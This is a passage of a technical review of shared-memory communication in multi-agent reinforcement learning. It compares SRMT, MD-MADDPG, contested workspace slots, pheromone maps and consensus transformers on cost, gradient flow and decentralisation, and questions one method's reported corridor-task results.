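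Nobody tells the agents what to put in these vectors. The vectors also aren't addressed to particular agents, since each reader's attention determines which vectors it uses. In TarMAC, an earlier communication method, the receiver also weights the messages, by comparing its query with a key that each sender broadcasts alongside its message. Wittner groups such attention-based methods with explicit communication.

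SRMT has no schedule either, and an agent cannot stay silent even when nothing has changed. Pesce and Montana describe an alternative, SchedNet, in which a scheduler lets only some agents use the channel. Finally, SRMT's training does not penalize sending more or limit the traffic as the team grows. The width of the vector does cap what one agent can send in a step, so "unconstrained" is not literally true. Pesce and Montana regard the fixed size of their whole memory as a bandwidth limit, whereas SRMT's memory grows by 512 numbers with each additional agent.

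### Robots without a reliable network

In a simulator, the shared memory is an array on one machine. Sagirova and colleagues timed SRMT on a single graphics processor, so reading a teammate's slot involved no radio link. Real robots would have to send each other their memory vectors before each step. If a warehouse robot takes one step per second, 64 robots would each receive about one megabit per second, which a good wireless network can carry. With 1,024 robots, each would receive about 17 megabits per second, and sending every robot a separate copy of each vector would bring the team's total to about 17 gigabits per second.

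Losing a vector may be a worse problem than the network traffic needed to send it. In the worked attention example, agent A reads 0.88 when B is inside the corridor and 0 when neither agent is. If B's vector fails to arrive and A leaves out the missing slot, the softmax gives A's own slot all the weight, so A reads 0, as if the corridor were empty. If A instead keeps the last vector B sent, and B entered after the connection failed, A again reads 0. Sagirova and colleagues do not describe a time stamp on the slots that would show A how old a vector is. A designer could add one, and could train the agents with missing slots so that they learn to wait when in doubt.

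Sagirova and colleagues include among their study's limitations the assumptions that agents localise themselves perfectly, carry out their actions accurately and move in step with one another, but they do not list lost or late vectors. Wittner notes that few researchers have studied such imperfections, and cites one method in which agents accumulate information from messages that arrive after a fixed delay. SRMT has a one-step delay by design, but a network's delay can vary between robots and from second to second.

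Implicit signals in the strict sense still work when the network fails, because a robot can see a partner two cells ahead and back out of its way. An SRMT robot can do this too, since its own observations do not pass through the network. But if it has learned to rely on the shared memory slots to tell whether the corridor is occupied, it may enter when it should wait, and see its partner only when they are almost face to face.

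## Other ways to build a shared memory, and what each costs

SRMT gives every agent its own memory slot and lets every agent read all the slots, so memory, traffic and computation grow with the team. Other designs differ in who writes, who reads, how much the memory holds and how long an entry lasts. Some hold only a few numbers regardless of team size, which uses fewer resources but means agents have to overwrite one another's entries or compete to write.

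### One vector that agents rewrite in turn

Pesce and Montana extended MADDPG, an earlier CTDE method, by giving the agents a single common vector of 200 numbers. They called the result MD-MADDPG, for "memory-driven". Each agent has its own network weights.

Agents take turns within each time step. On its turn, agent $i$ encodes its observation as a vector $e_i$ and reads the common vector $m$ through a gate:

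$$k_i = \sigma(W^k_i[e_i, h_i, m]), \qquad r_i = m \odot k_i.$$

Here $h_i$ is the context vector, a second encoding of the observation that only this gate uses. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gate value near 0 hides a memory entry from the agent, and a value near 1 lets it through unchanged.

The agent then rewrites the vector:

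$$c_i = \tanh(W^c_i[e_i, m]), \quad g_i = \sigma(W^g_i[e_i, m]), \quad f_i = \sigma(W^f_i[e_i, m]),$$

$$m' = g_i \odot c_i + f_i \odot m.$$

The candidate $c_i$ is the content the agent might add. The input gate $g_i$ sets how much of it goes in, and the forget gate $f_i$ sets how much of the old content stays. The agent chooses its action based on $e_i$, $r_i$ and $m'$, and the next agent starts from $m'$.

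Suppose one entry of the vector has come to mean "the corridor is occupied" and is currently 0. Agent A is about to enter and writes with $c = 0.9$, $g = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, so the entry becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.81$. Agent B can't see A, but it reads 0.81 and waits. To keep the warning in memory, B must write with $g$ near 0 and $f$ near 1.

Agents in MD-MADDPG take turns, so the second agent can learn the first agent's choice within the same step. This is possible because the policies are deterministic and the first agent's memory entry can already contain its decision. In SRMT, the outcome of an agent's choice takes two steps to reach its partner. Taking turns also breaks ties, since the agent that writes first can commit and the other can adapt. But later agents have to wait for earlier ones, which brings MD-MADDPG close to the Multi-Agent Transformer and so to central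 control.

Entries in the vector also decay faster in larger teams, because every agent's forget gate acts on the vector once per step. If every gate value is 0.99, 82 per cent of an entry remains after ten steps with two agents. With 64 agents, 53 per cent remains after one step and less than 0.2 per cent after ten.

Pesce and Montana tested teams of two on six simulated tasks. They compared MD-MADDPG with plain MADDPG, whose agents share nothing while acting, and with a version in which every agent receives all observations. The table gives the mean reward over 1,000 test episodes.

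| Task | MADDPG | All observations shared | MD-MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the landmarks | −2.30 | −2.29 | −2.27 |
| The same, with limited sight | −2.62 | −2.67 | −2.68 |
| Reach them at the same moment (Synchronous Navigation) | 76 | 193 | 93 |
| Reach them one after the other | 126 | 118 | 130 |
| Reach them, then swap | 126 | 87 | 130 |
| Waterworld | 262 | 99 | 504 |

The memory made no difference on the two easy tasks. It helped most in Waterworld, where two agents with limited sight must reach each piece of food together while avoiding poison. MD-MADDPG agents caught 26 pieces of food per episode, against 14 for MADDPG. Agents that shared all their observations did worse there than agents that shared nothing, so more information alone can't explain the gain. The common vector also carries information from earlier steps, which may have helped because the task is a series of joint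 captures.

In Synchronous Navigation, MD-MADDPG earned less than half the reward of observation sharing. Pesce and Montana suggest that pooling the observations was enough for the agents to time their arrival. Their ablations also point to a problem with the read gate. Removing the context vector $h_i$ raised MD-MADDPG's score on this task to 190, about the same as observation sharing, but sharply reduced its score in Waterworld, to 31.

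Removing the read or write operation altogether made the reward collapse everywhere. On the first navigation task, it fell to −35 without reading and −9 without writing. But MADDPG scores −2.30 on that task with no memory at all, so these drops can't measure how much the communication helped. The comparison with MADDPG is a better guide to that.

Larger teams gained little from MD-MADDPG's shared memory. On the first navigation task, it had the best reward with three to six agents, but its lead over MADDPG was only 0.02 with five agents and 0.15 with six, where rewards were about −11 and −18. With six agents and limited sight, it scored −39.8, well below MADDPG's −18.7. These 2019 experiments used small teams and simple worlds, so they are mainly an early demonstration that agents can learn to use a common vector.

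Pesce and Montana proposed, as future work, that only a relevant subset of agents should change the memory at any one time.

### A few slots that modules compete to write

*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) uses a rule of that kind in a neighbouring field. It draws on the same theory of the brain as SRMT, but adopts the theory's limit on writing as well as its broadcast. The memory has a small, fixed number of slots, often eight or fewer. Modules compete to write to them, and then every module reads all of them.

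In SRMT, the agents supply the queries and the slots supply the keys. For writing, Goyal and colleagues reverse this. If $M$ holds the slots and $R$ holds the states of the modules, one per row, the new content is

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{(M\tilde W_Q)(R\tilde W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)R\tilde W_V.$$

Each slot's weights over the modules add up to one, so a module can gain influence over a slot only if others lose some. Input and forget gates then blend the result with the slot's old content, much as in MD-MADDPG. Each module reads the slots through ordinary cross-attention.

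Suppose four robots compete for one slot and their scores are 3, 1, 0 and 0. With this soft competition, their weights are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04, so the slot holds mostly the first robot's content and a little of the others'. Top-$k$ competition keeps only the $k$ highest scores. With $k = 2$ the weights become 0.88, 0.12, 0 and 0, and with $k = 1$ only the first robot writes to the slot.

The idea suits information that everyone needs. Goyal and colleagues give the example of driving, where a module that detects a child on the street should override the routine ones. In a warehouse, though, most conflicts involve only two or three robots. If a hundred corridors each have a conflict at once, eight slots can't hold a hundred separate reports, and an alert that matters to one pair has to compete for a slot with alerts that matter to other pairs.

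None of the reported experiments involves a team of separate agents. The modules are parts of one network, such as the positions in a transformer's input. On a video task that requires following a hidden object, a transformer with the workspace reached 71.3 per cent accuracy with soft competition and 71.1 per cent with top-5, compared with 70.8 per cent for ordinary self-attention. On Atari games, the workspace improved a ten-module network's performance by a median factor of 1.13 on the first game it learned and 1.11 on the second, but the ten modules together control one player. The paper's appendix gives a training time for a StarCraft task but no score.

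One result suggests that a shared memory can be too large as well as too small. In a task of predicting how balls bounce, Goyal and colleagues measured how well the network kept the balls apart in its internal representation, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.28 without a workspace, 0.15 with two slots, 0.92 with five, 0.89 with eight and 0.35 with ten. It is unclear whether this carries over to robots, because modules in one network sit on the same machine and never wait for a message.

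With separate robots, soft competition would require every robot's vector to reach whichever machine computes the slots, because every vector contributes to every slot. Top-$k$ competition could save traffic. Each robot already has a copy of the slots, so it could compute its own eight scores, broadcast them, and send its vector only if it won. With slots as wide as SRMT's, a losing robot would send 32 bytes instead of 2,048, but the team would need an extra round of messages in every step.

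### Marks that fade with time

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in the environment, such as the scent trails of ants. Several learning methods copy it with digital pheromones, which are numbers that agents leave at places on a map.

*Stigmergic Independent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2019) sets three rules for such a map. Deposits from different agents in the same area add up. Each new deposit spreads a little into its surroundings. The amount falls at a fixed rate where agents already stand. An agent senses the map only within a certain range.

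More recently, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) combined a map of this kind with deep reinforcement learning for agents with a restricted field of view. As agents move, they update a virtual map laid over the environment. At every step, the amount $\rho$ at a place loses a fixed fraction $\alpha$ and gains $\beta$ from any activity there:

$$\rho_{t+1} = \rho_t - \alpha\rho_t + \beta.$$

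Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta$ is 1 where a robot has just been and 0 elsewhere. A robot that passes once leaves a mark of 1, which drops to 0.35 after ten steps and to about 0.01 after 44. A robot that stays in one place drives the value there towards $\beta/\alpha = 10$, so a jam stands out from normal traffic.

A pheromone map helps agent A at the mouth of a long corridor when another robot has recently gone in ahead of it. That robot may be ten cells inside and out of sight, but its trail grows stronger towards the inside, so A can tell which way it went. The map records what happened at each place, so it doesn't help if the other robot entered from the far end and has left no marks near A. SRMT covers this case because its slots hold information from each agent one step ago, wherever that agent was.

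Storing information at the place it describes also avoids a problem with SRMT on large maps, where an agent may read that a teammate is stuck at a junction without learning which junction. But a single number doesn't show how many robots passed or when. One robot that passed ten steps ago leaves almost the same value (0.349) as the combined value left by two that passed 16 and 17 steps ago (0.352).

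Pheromones can also help agents divide up work. In the box-pushing tasks of *Scalable, Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Methods Inspired by Stigmergy and Ant Colonies* (2021), separate pheromones guide agents around the map and mark the boxes. In one sample run, an agent began pushing a box towards a hole, then stayed near the hole while a second agent finished pushing it. The run shows that a handover can happen, but it doesn't measure how much the pheromones improve on other methods.

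Any ant that walks over real scent on the floor can smell it, but a digital map needs a machine to maintain it and a connection to every robot. A robot that loses its connection also loses access to the marks. Deleting the map would change neither the legal moves nor the rewards, so by the criterion used earlier it is a shared memory and not part of the environment.

### Stored episodes and a central consensus

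Other methods have similar names but share something quite different while the agents act. *Multi-Agent In-Context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes MAICC, a system that adapts to new tasks without changing its weights. An agent turns its episode so far into a vector, searches a store of recorded episodes for similar ones with high returns, and adds these to its transformer's input. Early in a new task, the store consists mostly of recordings from other tasks, and later mostly of the team's own attempts. On a varied set of StarCraft battles, where a complete victory earns 20 points, this mixture scored 14.5, compared with 12.2 for the new attempts alone and 11.2 for the old recordings alone.

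The system adds a recording only after an episode ends, so nothing agent B sees during the episode can change what agent A finds in the store. A might learn from the recordings that robots from the left usually go first, but not that B is in the corridor now. Agents do receive the team's reward as an input, which can reveal some of what is happening now. In one test, the team earned 0.33 whenever an agent first reached the food, so the others could learn that someone had found it.

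At the other extreme, *Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) describes the Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer (CMAT), a central network that receives all agents' observations at every step. CMAT compresses them into one vector and refines it over several rounds, and all agents then act on it at the same time. It did better than other centralised and decentralised methods in most of the paper's tests on StarCraft, simulated robots and football. However, it needs all observations in one place, and the consensus vector lasts for only one step.

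CMAT cannot break a tie between two agents with identical observations. Its encoder has no position marks, so both agents get the same encoding and the same consensus vector, and then draw their actions independently. In the XOR game they would still be limited to one half.

### Counting the cost

The comparison below is for a team of 1,024 agents and slots of 512 numbers each, the size used in SRMT's model for large maps.

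| Design | Who writes | Who reads | Numbers stored | How long an entry lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slot per agent (SRMT) | Each agent, in its own slot | All agents | 524,288 | One step |
| One common vector (MD-MADDPG) | All agents, in turn | All agents, in turn | 200 | Until forget gates erase it |
| Eight contested slots | Agents that win the competition | All agents | 4,096 | Until forget gates erase it |
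| Pheromone map of 256 × 256 cells | Each agent, where it is | Agents nearby | 65,536 | Fades at a fixed rate |
| Stored episodes (MAICC) | The system, after each episode | Each agent, by similarity | Grows with each episode | All attempts at a task |
| Consensus vector (CMAT) | A central network | All agents | One vector | One step |

The main computing cost of attention is the number of scores, one for every pair of query and key. Suppose that each agent contributes one token. If $n$ agents each read $n$ slots, one head in one layer computes $n^2$ scores. With $s$ contested slots, the slots score the agents in order to write and the agents score the slots in order to read, which makes $2sn$. For 1,024 agents and eight slots,

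$$n^2 = 1{,}048{,}576 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2sn = 16{,}384,$$

so the contested slots need 64 times fewer scores. The advantage disappears in small teams. The two counts are equal at $n = 2s$, or 16 agents, and for the two agents in the corridor, full reading takes 4 scores where eight contested slots would take 32.

If each agent read only the 16 nearest slots, the team would again need just 16,384 scores. According to Wittner, information from distant agents arrives late or not at all in such sparse networks, even when agents in between pass it on.

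A single shared vector needs no attention scores. In MD-MADDPG, the gates and the candidate take about 400,000 multiplications per agent, a modest number for current hardware. The longer delay comes from agents waiting their turn. If each agent needed one millisecond to read, write and pass the vector on, 1,024 agents would take over a second for a single step. SRMT agents can all compute at once because they read what the others wrote one step earlier. CMAT requires both attention scores and waiting, since its encoder compares every agent with every other and its consensus by default takes as many rounds as there are agents.

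A pheromone map requires agents to read the least data. An agent that senses 11 × 11 cells reads 121 numbers, or 484 bytes, regardless of team size, while an SRMT agent in a team of 1,024 reads about 2.1 MB.

SRMT computes more scores than the calculation with one token per agent gives, because each agent queries the slots with all ten of its vectors. For 1,024 agents, that makes about 10.5 million scores per attention head, and the large model has eight attention heads. Most of this work is unnecessary in a single block like the one in Sagirova and colleagues' equations. The action and value heads there use only the last of the ten output vectors, the memory head uses only the first, and no vector affects another after the cross-attention, so the network could skip the other eight queries without changing any result.

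Sagirova and colleagues measured speed and memory use on one graphics processor, an NVIDIA A100, with and without the shared memory.

| Agents | Steps per second, shared | Steps per second, not shared | Memory, shared | Memory, not shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 1,370 MB | 1,370 MB |
| 64 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 1,370 MB | 1,370 MB |
| 128 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1,370 MB | 1,370 MB |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,754 MB | 1,370 MB |
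| 512 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2,906 MB | 1,370 MB |
| 1,024 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7,520 MB | 1,376 MB |

They conclude that sharing has no significant effect on speed, which falls almost in proportion to the number of agents. The figures largely support this up to 512 agents. Sharing makes the system 10 to 15 per cent slower at the three smallest sizes, and each agent takes four to five milliseconds per step with or without it. Most of the time must therefore go to work that the program does once for each agent, such as encoding its observation, while the work that grows quadratically with the number of agents takes too little time to notice.

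At 1,024 agents, speed falls more than proportionally, from 0.4 to 0.1 steps per second instead of halving to 0.2. Rounding can't explain the difference, since any speed that rounds to 0.4 would round to 0.2 after halving.

Memory use shows the quadratic growth clearly. Sharing adds 384 MB at 256 agents, 1,536 MB at 512 and 6,144 MB at 1,024, so the extra quadruples whenever the team doubles. The attention scores are too small to explain this, as they take up only 320 MB for the largest team. But the increase matches another quantity exactly. If the program kept a separate copy of all the slots for each reader, the copies for 1,024 agents would take up

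$$1{,}024 \times 1{,}024 \times 512 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 2{,}048 \text{ MB},$$

counting $2^{20}$ bytes to the megabyte, and three such sets make 6,144 MB. The same formula gives 384 and 1,536 MB for the smaller teams. The program probably stores the slots, their keys and their values once for every agent, although all three are the same for the whole team because the agents share their weights. Storing them once would take 6 MB, so most of the measured increase comes from the way the program runs on a single machine. In a real fleet, each robot would need its own 6 MB copy.

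## How agents learn to write what others can use

Each SRMT agent receives rewards for progress towards its own goal. If agent A writes that it is inside the corridor and agent B therefore waits, A crosses sooner, but A receives no separate reward for writing the message.

PPO reinforces a move by raising its probability, but a memory vector has no probability to raise because it is computed deterministically from the agent's inputs. Training can change what an agent writes only through the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the training objective. Some part of the objective must therefore depend on the vector.

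Reading is easier to learn than writing because B's choice to go or wait depends on what it reads, and B's own reward shows whether the choice was good.

### A gradient from reader to writer

Suppose A's memory vector is a single number, $m = wx$, where $x$ is 1 if A is in the corridor and $w$ is a weight in the memory head. B waits with probability $p = \sigma(vm)$, where $v$ is a weight B uses for reading. If B waits and the advantage is $\hat{A}$, the derivatives of PPO's objective $J$ at the start of an update are

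$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = \hat{A}(1-p)\,wx, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = \hat{A}(1-p)\,vx.$$

With $x = 1$, $\hat{A} = 1$, $v = 1$ and $w = 0.1$, B waits with probability 0.525. Updating $v$ by its derivative raises this only to 0.526, because A's signal is so weak that reading it better hardly helps. Updating $w$ by its derivative raises the probability to 0.64. The training program can compute the derivative for $w$ only if it backpropagates B's objective through A's vector. If it treats the vector as a fixed input, A learns nothing about writing from B's success.

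Each derivative also contains the other agent's weight, so A's gradient is zero if B ignores the slot ($v = 0$), and B's is zero if A's vector never varies ($w = 0$). Training can escape this because an untrained writer's random initial weights usually make its vector vary with what it sees.

DIAL (Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning, 2016) was an early method for learning what to communicate. According to Pesce and Montana, its channels are differentiable, so the gradient of the Q-function, which estimates an action's long-term reward, provides feedback on the messages. They contrast its simple, predetermined protocols with those of their own agents, which learn from experience what to store.

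### How far back the gradient reaches

Agent B reads at step 6 what agent A wrote at step 5, so the training program has to treat both steps as one calculation. Doing this for a whole episode takes a lot of computation. PPO programs for networks with memory therefore often use truncated backpropagation through time, which cuts recorded episodes into short sequences and supplies the memory each sequence began with, as *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) explains. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the program can't shuffle the steps of a sequence individually because the memory links them.

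Truncation stops gradients at the boundary between segments, but each segment still starts from the memory the previous one left. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) trains robot policies this way on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks. In its timing experiments, gradients instead flow through the full history before each decision.

Sagirova and colleagues list a "recurrence rollout" of 8 for the corridor. They don't define the term, but it most likely means segments of eight steps. At the first step of such a segment, the agents read stored vectors that no gradient can pass through, and at the other seven they read vectors written within the segment.

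The segment length limits the delay between writing and reading, but the reward can arrive after the segment ends. If agent B waits because of what it read and reaches its goal 30 steps later, the critic's estimate can still credit the wait. Learning to keep a record is harder. If agent A must still remember at step 25 that it entered at step 1, no single segment covers the whole interval.

The list leaves the segment length blank for the large maps. If that means one step, the memory head would keep its random starting weights, because a memory vector affects nothing until the step after it is written. The rest of the network could learn only to interpret whatever the head produced.

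Even with longer segments, a gradient passes between agents only if the program recomputes A's and B's segments together. If it recomputes B's segment but takes A's vectors from the recording, B's objective trains B's memory but not A's. If the corridor's batch of 16,384 steps counts each agent separately, it contains 2,048 segments, which the program would have to keep together as 1,024 pairs. The equations and training settings of Sagirova and colleagues fit either method, so they don't show whether a reader's reward trains the writer. The pseudocode in their appendix and their released code may show which method they used.

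### What shared weights contribute

If no gradient flows between agents, agent A learns to write only what helps A. What it writes can still help agent B, because both run the same network. If A learns to store the number of steps since it entered the corridor, B stores its own count in the same format. Each agent's cross-attention also covers its own slot, so the agent learns to read that format from its own vector. With separate weights, an agent would have to learn a different format for each partner.

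An agent may not need the information its teammates need. In the middle of a long corridor, agent A can follow its planned route without knowing how far it has come, but agent B has to know whether A is inside. The T-maze is a clearer case because one agent stays in place with the hint while the other has to choose a branch. Unless the stationary agent's reward depends on its partner's choice, its own objective doesn't train it to store the hint. The moving agent would then succeed only if a gradient passed from it to the stationary agent, or if the memory head happened to preserve the hint without being trained to.

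The contents of the memory don't show whether agents have learned to write what others can use. In their 2024 workshop paper, Sagirova and colleagues measured the cosine distance between two agents' memory vectors, which is small when the vectors point in similar directions. It fell as the agents approached each other and rose after one of them reached its goal and disappeared. They take this as a sign that the memories reflect how far apart the agents are. But agents close together in a corridor also have similar surroundings, and a shared network tends to turn similar observations into similar vectors, whether or not another agent reads them.

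Sharing a network can also hinder learning. *GradPS* (Qin, Liu and colleagues) reports that a shared network learns efficiently from its samples but can contain "futile neurons", whose updates cancel out because the agents' gradients conflict. Suppose agent A's objective would raise a weight in the memory head by 0.3 to store a step count, and agent B's would lower it by 0.3 to store which way its partner was heading. The weight then doesn't change, and neither agent learns to store what it needs.

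### Whose interests the training signal serves

If gradients do pass between agents, A's vector changes in the direction that helps B. The objective weights B's choice by B's advantage, so training doesn't credit A's writing with what A gains when B waits. A might cross sooner if it always wrote that it was inside, but no gradient rewards it for misleading B.

In the corridor, the two agents' interests mostly coincide. With the discount factor of 0.9716 that Sagirova and colleagues used, reaching the goal 30 steps later is still worth 0.42 of reaching it now, while a permanent standoff earns nothing, so B's own reward favours waiting. On the large maps, an agent receives 0.01 for following its planned path and nothing otherwise. A robot that steps aside for a teammate loses 0.01 and gains nothing unless the teammate was also blocking it. It therefore has little reason to read that a robot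 behind it is stuck, and its objective gives the stuck robot no reason to write that message.

A shared team reward would include the teammate's gain in B's advantage. With 64 agents, though, most of that reward would reflect what the other 63 did, making it harder to tell whether any one agent's choice had helped.

A critic that sees more than one agent's data can help separate the causes. In MD-MADDPG, each agent's critic receives the observations and actions of all agents during training, so it can learn that A crossed quickly because B waited, instead of crediting A's move alone. The critic doesn't receive the memory, so it can evaluate an entry only through the actions that follow. Its input also grows with the number of agents. For 64 agents with SRMT's large observations and five possible moves each, the input would contain $64 \times (363 + 5) = 23{,}552$ numbers.

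SRMT's critic uses only an agent's own observations and the memory slots to estimate that agent's future reward. It still provides a signal for learning to read the memory, because B can't predict how long it will take to reach its goal without knowing whether A is in the way. This signal is available even if B hasn't yet tried the right action. Sagirova and colleagues give the critic's error a weight of 0.5 in the training loss. If gradients pass between agents, this error also trains A to write what B needs for its prediction.

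### Is the training decentralised?

Sagirova and colleagues write that SRMT "maintains decentralization throughout training and execution". Their main argument is that it has no joint Q-function, which QPLEX and similar methods use in training to score the combined actions of the team. Each SRMT agent collects its own reward, and its critic estimates only that reward. Sagirova and colleagues add that agents read only information from earlier steps, and call this "fundamentally different from CTDE, where a central critic conditions on joint actions".

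SRMT differs from CTDE methods in having no joint critic, so it never has to feed all the agents' actions into one network, and its number of weights doesn't grow with the team. The one-step delay doesn't support the contrast, because it concerns how agents act, and CTDE methods also let each agent choose its own action.

A joint critic is only one way to centralise training. Sagirova and colleagues assume homogeneous agents and train one policy for all of them. A single process collects every agent's experience and updates that policy. Training on the large maps took about ten days on one GPU. The critic also takes the whole team's memory vectors as input, so each agent's value estimate can depend on what all the others have seen, up to the previous step. Fully decentralised learning, as Amato defines it, rules this out.

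Sagirova and colleagues place SRMT in a middle category, a "decentralized setting with networked agents", where agents share local information. That label describes how the agents act, but their training is better described as centralised without a joint critic.

The label matters to anyone who wants robots to keep learning while they work, without a central computer. Each robot would have its own copy of the policy, and the copies would drift apart unless the robots regularly combined their updates. The large model has 17 million weights, so one exchange at 32-bit precision would take about 68 MB per robot. If gradients also passed between agents, each reader would have to return a different set of 512 derivatives to every writer. With 64 robots, that would add a total of 8.3 MB for each step of training data, as much as sending each memory vector separately to every reader.

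### Why agents trained apart would not share a code

Nothing in the reward determines which number in a memory vector should mean what. Take a trained corridor network and reorder the 16 numbers in every vector it uses, then reorder the weights to match. If $P$ is the matrix that does the reordering, the keys for the slots stay the same:

$$(MP)(P^\top W_K) = MW_K.$$

Here $P$ reorders the numbers within each slot, not the slots themselves. The values stay the same for the same reason. The new network chooses the same actions and earns the same reward, but writes in a different code. There are $16!$, or about 21 trillion, such orderings, and separate training runs start from different random weights, so nothing makes them arrive at the same one.

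Suppose A's network uses the first number for "inside the corridor" and the second for "backing out", and B's network uses the opposite order. A enters and writes (0.9, 0.1). B reads that A is backing out and enters too. This is worse than an empty slot, because B acts on a false report.

Agents don't need identical weights to write what others can use, as long as they train together. MD-MADDPG's agents have separate weights, but they learned to use a shared memory vector because each adapted to what the other wrote during training.

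The runs of Sagirova and colleagues could be used to test agents that trained separately. For some of the corridor's reward functions, they trained SRMT ten times from different random seeds and averaged the scores, with both agents in a team running copies of one network. Pairing agents from different runs would give 45 mixed teams, and comparing these with the original teams would show how much of the success depends on a code that the two agents learned together. The test would also need mixed teams of RMT agents, which have no shared memory, because agents from different runs may disagree about who goes first even without it.

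## Tests with two agents in a corridor and a T-maze

Sagirova and colleagues first tested SRMT on the two-agent corridor task. They later added a T-maze, in which one agent has a hint about which way to turn and the other has to make the turn. Agents can solve the corridor without exchanging information, but in the T-maze the agent making the turn can only guess unless its partner shares the hint.

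### The corridor task and its rewards

The agents trained on 16 maps, with corridor lengths drawn uniformly from 3 to 30 cells. Each agent saw a window of five by five cells, and an episode lasted at most 512 steps. Training took 20 million steps, or about an hour on one graphics processor.

Sagirova and colleagues report three measures. The cooperative success rate (CSR) is the share of episodes in which both agents reach their goals. The individual success rate (ISR) is the share of agents that reach theirs. The path cost, which they call the sum of costs, is the total number of steps the two agents take, so lower is better.

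They trained each method several times, using five different reward functions. All five give +1 for reaching the goal but differ in how they treat the steps before that.

| Reward function | Moving towards the goal | Any other move | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional | +0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving Negative | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Dense | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Directional Negative | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

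The first three are the main ones. Sagirova and colleagues compare Directional to an airport baggage system, where delivery matters most but progress is slightly better than standing still. Moving Negative represents warehouse robots whose batteries drain faster when they move. Sparse gives agents no guidance before they reach the goal.

Moving Negative is the hardest reward function to learn from, probably because it penalizes moving more than waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9716, an agent that waits forever loses $0.005/(1-0.9716) \approx 0.18$ in discounted reward, while one that keeps moving and never arrives loses twice as much. Until an agent has learned to reach its goal, it does best by standing still, but then it never finds the +1. Under Directional, an agent receives a positive reward from its first step along the planned path.

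The Sparse and Dense results are averaged over ten training runs and the others over five. Sagirova and colleagues note that success is nearly binary, with agents either learning to cooperate and scoring close to the maximum or failing and scoring zero. A CSR of 0.8 over five runs therefore usually means that four teams learned the task and one did not.

### Where sharing makes a difference

The comparison methods include RMT, which is SRMT with private memories, and a transformer with no memory vector at all. RATE, the Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory, was designed for single agents, so Sagirova and colleagues trained and ran it without any exchange between agents. MAMBA does have communication: its agents use a transformer to update their world models, which are learned simulations of the environment. QPLEX uses information from the whole team only in training. The current version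 of the SRMT preprint reports these CSR values:

| Method | Directional | Moving Negative | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRMT | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| RMT | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Transformer without memory | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| RATE | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| MAMBA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QPLEX | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The RMT row is probably wrong. Under Directional, RMT's path cost is 127.0 and SRMT's is 126.7, which can't be right if three in ten RMT episodes failed. Methods that never succeed have a path cost of 306, and successful runs cost about 127. If every run either succeeds or fails outright, the success rate follows from the cost:

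$$\text{CSR} \approx \frac{306 - \text{path cost}}{306 - 127}.$$

| Method | Path cost (Directional, Moving Negative, Sparse) | CSR implied by the cost | CSR reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRMT | 126.7, 167.2, 130.9 | 1.00, 0.78, 0.98 | 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 |
| RATE | 126.8, 197.5, 151.4 | 1.00, 0.61, 0.86 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 |
| RMT | 127.0, 179.6, 145.3 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.90 | 0.7, 0.3, 1.0 |

After rounding, the estimate matches all six reported values for SRMT and RATE but none of the three for RMT. The 2024 workshop paper by Sagirova and colleagues agrees with the estimate. It lists RMT among the methods that solve the task under Directional and gives it a CSR of 0.9 under Sparse. Under Moving Negative, it describes a clear advantage for SRMT and RMT over methods without memory, which contradicts an RMT score of 0.3 against 0.4 for the memoryless transformer. The most likely RMT values are therefore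 about 1.0 under Directional, 0.7 under Moving Negative and 0.9 under Sparse.

The correction changes the apparent effect of sharing. With the reported row, sharing raises success from 0.3 to 0.8 under Moving Negative but does not raise it under Sparse. With the corrected row, most of the improvement over the memoryless transformer comes from adding a memory vector, which raises success from 0.4 to 0.7 under Moving Negative and from 0.7 to 0.9 under Sparse. Sharing that memory adds about 0.1 in each case. Under Directional, neither helps, because the memoryless transformer already succeeds every time.

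A difference of 0.1 is small for five or ten runs. Under Sparse, RMT's cost of 145.3, with a standard deviation of 49.9, is roughly what nine successful runs and one failed run would produce, so the gap in success between SRMT and RMT may be due to a single run. Sagirova and colleagues nevertheless report that the two methods' scores under Sparse differ significantly, with $p < 0.001$ on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares scores in pairs. With ten pairs, one per training run, the smallest $p$-value this test can produce is $1/2^{10} \approx 0.00098$, which requires a one-sided test and a better score for SRMT in every pair. They more likely paired individual evaluations, of which each run had ten. Ten evaluations of one failed network are not independent, so the test would then overstate the evidence.

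SRMT also had an advantage because Sagirova and colleagues tuned its learning rate and entropy coefficient (which controls how much agents explore). An earlier version of the preprint lists the same settings for all models, so RMT and the memoryless transformer may have done better with settings tuned for them.

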